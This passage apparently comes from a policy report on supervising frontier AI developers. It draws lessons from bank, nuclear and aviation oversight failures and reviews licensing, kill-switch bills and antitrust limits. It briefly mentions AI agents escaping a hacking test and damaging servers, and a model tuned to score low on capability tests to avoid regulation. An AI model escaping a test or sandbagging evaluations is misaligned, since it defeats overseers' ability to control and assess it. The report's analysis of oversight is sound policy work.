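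The Los Angeles Times described the pressure and the forged signatures in late 2013, but the OCC did not examine Wells Fargo's oversight of sales practices until 2015. According to the Treasury inspector general's report *Prior to 2015, OCC Missed Opportunities to Analyze and Address Inappropriate Sales* (2020), examiners later said that they had competing priorities and limited resources, and that the bank's good reputation had made its explanations believable.

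This case suggests that access to pay records would not be enough to reveal an AI developer's incentives. The examiners knew the sales target, the bonus scheme and the number of complaints, but they also needed to take a sample of complaints and find out what had happened in each. Similarly, an inspector at OpenAI who learned of an alert like the one on 27 June would have to read the agents' logs, not just confirm that the company had a procedure for alerts.

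### A corroded reactor at Davis-Besse

Nuclear supervisors have given way to commercial pressure too. In 2001 NRC staff feared that the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had dangerous cracks in its reactor, and drafted an order to shut it down by the end of the year for an inspection. The owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for a planned shutdown in the spring. The NRC and FirstEnergy compromised on mid-February.

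Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole into the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had let the plant keep running largely to limit the company's losses. The NRC had the power and much of the evidence it needed to shut the plant down, but it weighed a danger that nobody had yet confirmed against a loss the company was sure to suffer, a choice that an AI supervisor would often face too.

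### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. A software system called MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor, and a false reading could set it off.

Boeing had a financial reason to treat MCAS as a minor change. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training, which a major new system might have required. An inspector who read only the safety documents would not have learned about this contract.

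The inspector general of the Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent department, found in an audit that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The auditors also concluded that Boeing's arrangements did not give enough independence to the employees who acted for the FAA. According to Business Jet Traveler, one of those employees had raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016, including about MCAS switching on repeatedly, but did not pass them on to the FAA.

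FAA managers also overruled the agency's technical experts at Boeing's request, according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the 737 MAX could have 15 more fatal accidents over the fleet's lifetime if Boeing did not fix the fault. It warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash came about three months after the estimate.

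Boeing and the FAA had both followed the established certification process. This should worry anyone who wants to judge AI developers mainly by whether they follow their own procedures. Senate Commerce Committee staff reported that, after the crashes, Boeing improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how fast pilots reacted when MCAS failed.

Congress tightened the rules on delegation in 2020, but in January 2024 a panel blew off another 737 MAX in flight. In June 2024, FAA head Mike Whitaker told senators that the agency had been too hands-off and had relied too much on auditing paperwork. The FAA sent more inspectors into the factories and capped Boeing's monthly production of the aircraft.

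### How much of this is regulatory capture?

Regulatory capture occurs when an overseer drifts towards serving the interests of those it oversees. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, which its Democratic staff wrote, blames capture for the FAA's weak oversight of Boeing. The term also fits Beim's description of the New York Fed. It fits the Wells Fargo case less well, because the examiners there seem to have been more trusting and overstretched than eager to please.

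Agarwal and colleagues found that state bank examiners were most lenient where local unemployment was high, which suggests that they worried about hurting the local economy. Examiners were also more lenient where their agencies had less money and fewer skilled staff. The study found no support for the common suspicion of a "revolving door", in which officials go easy on companies that may later hire them.

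These findings come from one industry, and the revolving door could matter more in AI, where the private rewards are much larger. A ban on moving straight to a supervised company still seems sensible. Senior US bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they examined. But such a ban wouldn't stop an official from being lenient with a developer for the sake of the economy. Governments that want their AI companies to beat foreign rivals may put a supervisor under the same kind of pressure as a state examiner in a depressed town. Having a different agency promote the industry would help, although ministers or presidents could still pressure the supervisor.

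### What carries over to AI developers

There are few frontier developers, so a supervisor could afford to have staff at all of them. Ten inspectors at each of six companies would cost $30 million a year, at $500,000 per inspector including overheads. Anthropic earned that much about every four hours in the third quarter of 2026. The inspectors could also notice a good safeguard at one company and ask the others why they lacked it.

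But having few companies to supervise makes it harder to learn whether supervision works. The banking studies compared hundreds of institutions, and nobody could draw firm conclusions from six developers. Each developer is also important enough to complain directly to the president, which few small banks can do.

The fast pace of change in AI is a reason to prefer resident inspectors to yearly visits. In 2013, the OCC's examiners skipped tests of Wells Fargo's sales practices and planned to do them in 2015. A frontier AI developer might replace its models several times in two years.

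Detailed rules for AI developers would also become outdated quickly. A nuclear inspector can use much the same checklist for years because the reactor stays the same. An AI inspector would need broader authority to ask about new activities, like the authority bank examiners gained when finance began to change faster.

AI expertise is scarce, and a government can't match the shares that developers give their researchers. American bank regulators can pay more than most federal agencies, which narrows the gap with banks, but similar pay would still fall far short of what AI developers offer. A supervisor might do better by recruiting people who have already made their money, or by pairing a few AI specialists with investigators who know how to question managers and trace decisions. Much of the work at Wells Fargo, for example, would have required persistence more than technical brilliance.

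The Little Rock office also shows the risk of relying on a small team. It lost most of its supervisors in a few months and took about two years to recover. A developer could do similar damage to an AI supervisor by hiring five of its best people.

Bank examiners can count bad loans and measure capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses. AI inspectors have no comparable agreed measure of safety, so their ratings would depend heavily on judgement. Ratings of bank management also depend heavily on judgement, and state and federal examiners differed most on these.

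A nuclear inspector can check whether a plant records and repairs its faults without calculating the probability of a meltdown. An AI inspector could start with similar factual checks.

That requires records, which many organisations don't keep. In *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI* (2026), Anna August, who audits AI systems for a living, describes auditing a university's chatbot that had opened students' personal files without needing them. The engineers had fixed the fault but made no official record of it, because no rule required one. August says most organisations she asks for records of such near misses have none. A supervisor could make developers keep these records, whereas someone there at the developer's invitation can only ask.

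### Embedded evaluators and bank examiners

Amodei's comparison with bank examiners holds for much of the daily work. Like examiners, METR's team at Anthropic works inside the company, and METR can compare the practices of several competing developers. Both groups may also become reluctant to criticize people they see every day, a problem Beim found at the New York Fed.

The comparison fails on legal powers, as the table shows.

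| | Bank examiners | METR's team at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Why they can be there | Federal law | Anthropic's consent |
| What they can see | Everything about the bank's affairs | What Anthropic agrees to show them |
| If staff mislead them | Possible criminal charges | METR can complain to Anthropic or the public |
| If they find a serious danger | The regulator can order changes | METR can warn Anthropic and the public |
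| What the public learns | Formal orders, but few routine findings | METR's reports, apart from redactions |
| Who reviews their work | Inspectors general and Congress | No public body with a duty to do so |

These powers made a difference at Wells Fargo, though very late. Tolstedt pleaded guilty in 2023 to obstructing a bank examination. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing until it improved its management and controls. It lifted the limit in 2025. A manager at Anthropic who misled METR would not face the charge Tolstedt faced, and METR could not limit Anthropic's growth.

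METR has one advantage over bank examiners in that it can publish its criticism. Routine bank examinations stay confidential, partly because bad news could start a run on a bank. The public therefore couldn't see that the OCC had asked Wells Fargo in 2010 to improve its handling of complaints, or that the bank still hadn't done so properly in 2016. METR told the public within months that Anthropic had plausibly crossed a warning threshold. AI developers have no depositors who could start a run, so a public AI supervisor could probably publish more of its findings than a bank supervisor does.

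But the OCC's mistakes eventually came out, because its own reviewers and the Treasury's inspector general could go through the examiners' files. If METR's team overlooked 700 complaints at Anthropic, no official would have the job of finding out why.

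## Can the law limit what developers do, as well as how they report it?

The Federal Reserve could stop Wells Fargo from growing because Congress has given bank regulators power over a bank's activities as well as its reports. American AI developers face few limits of this kind. They can train a model of any size, use it in their own research and sell it without asking permission, although some states require them to publish a safety framework and follow it.

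### Ways to restrict an activity

A licence is usually the strictest tool. The law forbids an activity unless an agency permits it, which the agency does for applicants who meet certain conditions. For example, nobody may run a commercial nuclear reactor in the United States without a licence. An AI law could require a licence to train or release a very large model, or to operate as a frontier developer at all.

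A review before release gives the government time to examine a finished product. Depending on the law, officials may be able to block the sale or only give advice. But they would never see a model the company doesn't intend to sell, such as the research prototype that caused most of the damage in July.

US rules on dangerous pathogens show how a law could limit a developer's internal work. Laboratories must register before they hold any germ or toxin on a government list, and they need specific approval for some experiments, such as making a listed germ resistant to a useful drug. The rules apply whether or not the laboratory plans to sell anything. A similar rule for AI could forbid companies from running hacking tests on unreleased models without monitoring. It could also stop AI agents from doing research on their successors until an outsider has checked the company's controls.

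The law can also keep lines of business apart. The Glass-Steagall Act of 1933 separated ordinary banks from investment banks until Congress repealed the main barriers in 1999. A similar law for AI might bar cloud companies from owning shares in the developers they supply, which would remove one of the cloud companies' reasons to want larger models. Developers would also lose some of their biggest investors.

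Merger conditions are more limited. In 2011 Google bought ITA, whose software ran many flight-search sites. To settle the government's objections, Google agreed to keep licensing the software to rivals and to wall off those rivals' confidential data. But US merger law is about competition, so officials would struggle to justify a condition purely about safety. A developer that grows without buying other companies wouldn't face merger conditions.

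Finally, a court can issue an injunction ordering a company to stop doing something. An injunction can cover almost any conduct, but judges normally tie it to a violation that someone has proved or will probably prove.

### The ban on banks' own-account trading

The Volcker Rule, which Congress passed in 2010, is an example of a legal limit on activities. It forbids banks and their affiliates to trade securities and derivatives for their own short-term profit, and bars them from most investments in hedge funds and private equity funds. Paul Volcker, the former Federal Reserve chairman it is named after, thought that banks with government-insured deposits shouldn't gamble in the markets, because the public might have to pay for their losses.

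Banks may still trade for customers, hold securities that customers are likely to want soon, hedge their existing risks, and trade US government bonds. These exceptions make the rule hard to enforce. A bank that buys $50 million of a company's bonds could be stocking up for customers or betting that the price will rise, and the purchase looks the same either way. In 2012, before the rule took effect, JPMorgan lost more than $6 billion on derivatives that it had described as a hedge.

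Since regulators can't see a trader's intentions, they look for indirect evidence. A trading desk's stock must fit the demand it can reasonably expect from customers, and a hedge must reduce a risk that the bank can identify. The largest trading banks report figures on each desk's risks and profits, and their chief executives must confirm every year that the bank has a compliance programme. The rule also covers incentives, so a bank can't design the pay of staff who trade with customers to reward forbidden bets.

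Regulators can punish weak controls without proving that anyone made a forbidden trade. In 2017 the Federal Reserve fined Deutsche Bank $19.7 million for gaps in its compliance programme.

Regulators have also had to revise what counts as own-account trading. At first they presumed that any position a bank held for less than 60 days counted, unless the bank could show otherwise. They dropped this presumption in 2019 after banks complained that it caught a lot of ordinary business.

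The OCC estimated in 2014 that the Volcker Rule would cost the banks it supervises between about $0.4 billion and $4.3 billion, a wide range that mostly reflects uncertainty. The rule may also have hurt the banks' customers. Jack Bao, Maureen O'Hara and Xing Zhou found in *The Volcker Rule and Corporate Bond Market-Making in Times of Stress* (2018) that sharply downgraded bonds were harder to trade once the rule was in force. Dealers not covered by the rule took over some of the business, but not enough to offset the banks' withdrawal.

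It is less clear that banks became safer. In *Risk Targeting and Policy Illusions* (2018), Jussi Keppo and Josef Korte studied how banks reacted to the rule's announcement. Banks with large trading businesses shrank those businesses more than other banks did, but their overall risk didn't fall. They seem to have taken more risk elsewhere and used trading less for hedging.

A limit on AI-run research would raise a similar problem of deciding which work it covers. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for capabilities research depends on what counts as such research. An agent that fixes a bug in training software could be doing routine maintenance or speeding up the next model. An inspector could check the agents' task logs, the computing power each project used, and whether managers earned bonuses for faster progress. Bank regulators already had examiners inside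 the largest banks when the Volcker Rule was introduced, and an AI regulator would also need staff inside the developers.

### Could registration and licensing work for AI?

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) asked whether governments could make tools such as registration and licensing work. Under registration, a company gives the government information about itself or its models before going ahead. Under licensing, it must also wait for officials to review the information and approve.

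Officials first have to decide which models to cover. They can measure computing power fairly easily, but smaller models keep catching up with larger ones. Testing for dangerous abilities would address the concern more directly. However, researchers have no agreed measure of catastrophic risk, and a model can gain abilities after release through extra training, better prompts or new tools. A developer might also adjust a model so that it scores low on the test and avoids the rules. Nvidia did something similar when the United States restricted exports of powerful chips, designing slower ones that fell just below the limit.

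Registration also achieves little if nobody enforces it. Sponsors of US clinical trials must report their results to a federal database. In one sample that Guha and colleagues cite, almost 55 per cent of trials had broken the reporting rules. The penalties could reach thousands of dollars a day, but officials had avoided imposing them. Hedge funds, by contrast, misreported less after they had to register. A register would also help officials tell whether two accident reports concern the same model.

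Licensing is harder because officials must decide what is good enough. A crash test can imitate common road accidents, but a general-purpose model has no single use for a test to imitate. Developers also update their models often, so the law would have to define which changes require a new licence. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved 950 medical devices containing AI by August 2024 and has explored approving some planned updates in advance, but those devices do much narrower jobs than a frontier model.

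Guha and colleagues advise against rushing into heavy regulation or creating a new super-agency for AI. They would start with measures that give government better information, such as reports of harmful events, and with oversight of outside auditors.

Some of their concerns apply less to frontier developers in 2026. They feared that officials would receive more applications than they could handle, since Hugging Face hosted more than 120,000 models, but a law could be limited to the few companies that spend billions on training. They also doubted that language models added much to the danger of biological weapons, because Wikipedia offered similar pointers. But OpenAI now treats its own models as having "High" capability in that area.

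Their point about measurement is still strong, which is a reason to set conditions on developers' conduct. Officials may not know how to certify that a model is safe, but they could license only developers that monitor their internal tests and let security staff stop them.

### Senator Warner's two bills

Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced two bills in 2026 that would give the government access to models before release. The first, the *Secure A.I. Development Act*, would require developers to register frontier models and give the National Security Agency (NSA) each model's weights and technical details at least 21 days before release, according to PolicyRisk's summary. A company that failed to comply would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available, which is a small sum for a large developer.

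The bill text from Sen. Warner's office (2026) defines a frontier model by what it can do, with no threshold for computing power. It covers any model that performs well, or could be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health or safety. This definition would cover a small but dangerous model, but it would also lead to arguments over what "could be modified" means.

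Under the bill, the NSA would offer guidance but could not block a release or make the developer fix anything, as the law firm King & Spalding explains in *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*. The bill still goes further than President Trump's Executive Order 14409, under which companies may voluntarily submit models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release.

Warner's second bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, would create an AI Safety Board and require access 45 days before release. Warner introduced it on 24 September with two other Democrats, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim, and described its standards as enforceable. Five days later he asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects. The Republican Ted Cruz objected, according to Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety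 bill*. His objection stopped the bill before the November elections, but it doesn't show how many senators would have voted for it.

### Kill switches

John Kennedy, a Republican senator, proposed an "AI Emergency Button Act", which the press called a kill-switch bill. He tried to pass it by unanimous consent but failed, as The Express Tribune reported in *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). He clashed over the bill with Senator Rand Paul, a fellow Republican.

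A House bill from the Democrat Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) argues that lawmakers who want kill switches have not made clear who would use them, what they would shut off, or when that would be justified. These questions matter in practice because turning off a model that hospitals and power companies rely on could itself cause an emergency. Stopping one internal test would be much less disruptive, and it would have been enough in July.

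### Anthropic's draft and the Florida request

In October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also override some state laws, but Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

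Florida's attorney general has instead asked a court to stop new OpenAI models. The request doesn't require a new statute, but the state must persuade a judge that OpenAI's conduct violates existing law and that damages or fines would not be enough. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the US Supreme Court said a party seeking a preliminary injunction must show that irreparable harm is likely, not merely possible. State courts apply their own tests, which are often similar.

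A ban on all new models would also be very broad. If Florida proved a violation involving one product, a judge might think it fairer to order changes to that product. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach also seeks an injunction, but it concerns a more specific event. A judge there could order OpenAI to monitor its hacking tests without deciding whether its next model is safe.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | What they must show | Status |
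|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warner's AI Safety Board bill | A planned release, 45 days ahead | AI Safety Board | Nothing, to get access | Cruz's objection stopped it on 29 September 2026 |
| Kennedy's kill-switch bill | An emergency | Unclear, on Frazier's account of such proposals | Also unclear | An objection stopped it in mid-September 2026 |
| Anthropic's draft | Danger from a particular model | A court, at the government's request | An imminent catastrophic risk | Draft only; Anthropic promised changes in October 2026 |
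| Florida's request | An alleged violation of existing law | A court | A legal violation and the need for an order | Pending |

### How much proof should a block require?

The right standard depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose there is a probability p that a model is dangerous, in which case its release would cause harm H. If the model is safe, blocking it wastes benefits worth B. Blocking does more good than harm, on average, if pH is larger than (1 − p)B, which means that

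p > B / (B + H)

Suppose, using invented figures, that a 45-day delay would waste $1 billion and a dangerous release would cost $50 billion. The government should then order the delay if it thinks there is more than about a 2 per cent chance that the model is dangerous. For a much longer ban that wasted $25 billion, that chance would have to be above 33 per cent.

This calculation favours a low standard for short delays and a high one for long bans. Anthropic's test would be reasonable for permanently withdrawing a widely used model. But if judges took "imminent" to mean that a catastrophe would probably happen soon, the government could never order a short delay to investigate a 5 per cent risk. The calculation assumes that somebody uses the delay to find and fix the fault. Otherwise the public would lose the benefits for 45 days and then face the same danger.

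Any of these standards would have been hard to apply to the July breach. No release was planned, so Warner's 45-day period would not have started. The government could not have shown a court that a test likely to damage a few dozen servers was an imminent catastrophe. An official with a kill switch could have stopped the test, but only after hearing about the warnings, which OpenAI's own leaders had not fully understood.

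In a coalition letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups address this gap more directly by asking the Senate for binding standards set by government and for more examination of models before companies deploy them, "both internally and externally".

### Other bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act would use licensed verifiers and give the government an emergency power, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the bill. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), published by Rep. Trahan's office, defines catastrophic risk much as the state laws do. Unlike Anthropic's and Kennedy's proposals, the bill would also bring outsiders into the company before an emergency, so someone might already have evidence when one occurred.

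A 2025 bill from the Republican senator Josh Hawley would create a compulsory testing programme at the Department of Energy, with fines of at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Senator Bernie Sanders went further, proposing a permanent ban on superintelligence and a new cabinet department to police the industry, as Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

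In September Cruz was also working on a bill with the Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, which Semafor considered the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. Cruz said it would address catastrophic biological and nuclear risks. Around the same time, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted to give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. If Congress weakened the federal duties but kept the override, developers could have fewer obligations than they do now.

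### Objections to activity limits

A government with the power to block models can use it to punish a company it dislikes. Anthropic has particular reason to worry about this, because the Trump administration has designated it a supply-chain risk. In August, Sen. Warner and four other Democratic senators complained that the administration's oversight of new models was unpredictable and its standards opaque (Sen. Warner's office, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

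This makes Anthropic's insistence on a court easier to understand. But a law could let officials order a short delay on their own, provided they gave written reasons and the order lapsed unless a judge extended it. This would limit the damage from a spiteful order without making officials wait for a full hearing in an emergency.

**Barriers to entry.** Licences, like audits, are easier for large companies to afford. Guha and colleagues point to medicine, where a study put the median cost of bringing a new drug to market at about $1.1 billion. That figure includes more than the cost of the licence, since most of the money pays for research and trials, some of which companies might do anyway.

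An exemption for small companies could miss an important developer. OpenAI, for example, was fairly obscure before it released ChatGPT. The FRONTIER Act defines a "large" developer as one with at least $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years. These thresholds would exempt most start-ups but still cover a well-funded laboratory with few customers.

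When a law delays a model, the people who would have gained from it rarely know what they missed. Sam Peltzman argued in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) that stricter US drug rules after 1962 had sharply reduced the number of new drugs and done patients more harm than good. But an FDA reviewer's refusal to approve thalidomide spared many American families from the birth defects it caused elsewhere.

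Reviews also tend to lengthen when an agency lacks staff. The FDA's median review time for drug applications fell from 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992 to 10.1 months for standard applications in 2018. Researchers have suggested that some of the time saved came from accepting less evidence. A fixed 45-day review would avoid the worst delays, but officials might not finish their tests in time.

If the law delays only American developers, their Chinese competitors may catch up. Senator Mark Warner disagrees, saying that the country can strengthen AI safety without losing the race (PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026)). Whether he is right depends on the rule. Suppose American companies are three months ahead. A 45-day wait before release would use up half of their lead in products, but they could keep using the new model for research. A 45-day limit on internal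 research would slow the work that produces the lead.

The two goals therefore conflict most over internal use, where the July breach began. Requiring a company to monitor its tests would probably delay it much less than requiring it to stop them, so monitoring seems a better first requirement. A law can also apply to foreign companies that sell models in the United States, though it would be hard to enforce against someone who posts a model online for anyone to download.

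One objection to legal limits on what developers do is that regulators usually know less about a model than the company that made it, so they could easily block a safe model or approve a dangerous one. This objection is strongest when an official has to judge a model's abilities from scratch.

Lawmakers should also think carefully about who has to prove what. A licence requires the developer to show that it meets the conditions, whereas Anthropic's draft requires the government to show that the model is dangerous, although the company holds most of the evidence. One compromise would be to require the developer to prove simple facts, such as that its monitors work, and the government to prove its case for a long ban.

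### Antitrust law and joint limits

Developers could also agree among themselves to slow down. In September the state legislators behind the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois asked the leading companies to make an independently verified agreement to pace development until safety research caught up, according to Capitol Releases' *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* (2026).

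The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A promise not to release a better product before a certain date looks a lot like one. People harmed by an illegal agreement can sue for three times their losses.

A safety motive may not protect an agreement between AI companies from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court ruled that companies can't justify an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful. AI companies would be making a similar argument if they defended an agreement to stop racing by saying that the race was dangerous.

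Governments have reason to be suspicious, because companies can also agree to neglect safety. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment. They settled the case without a trial.

On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Speeches alone are fairly weak evidence of an agreement. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs must offer facts that plausibly suggest an actual agreement, and similar behaviour by competitors isn't enough. Each company may also decide to slow down by itself, as Anthropic did in November. But even a weak lawsuit could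 make company lawyers nervous about safety meetings with rivals.

Dario Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Each position makes sense for a different kind of cooperation. Companies can probably warn each other about how agents escaped from a test without much legal risk, but an agreement to limit training or release dates is much more likely to need legal protection.

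Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution is reasonable, since a broad exemption could let companies discuss prices or protect the current leaders in the name of safety. However, guidance offers companies limited protection, because their customers can still sue them even if the Justice Department says it doesn't intend to.

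The Defense Production Act lets the US government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims if they stay within the approved terms. The government used it during the COVID-19 pandemic to let companies coordinate medical supplies. Officials attend the companies' meetings, which makes it harder to use them to fix prices. An agreement to pace AI development under the Act would still depend on the president's support, and the defence would not apply under European competition law.

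A compulsory limit would avoid most of these problems. Companies can lobby together for one, because the Supreme Court held in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961) that antitrust law does not forbid competitors from jointly asking for legislation. If Congress then required every frontier developer to wait 45 days, each company could comply without promising its rivals anything.
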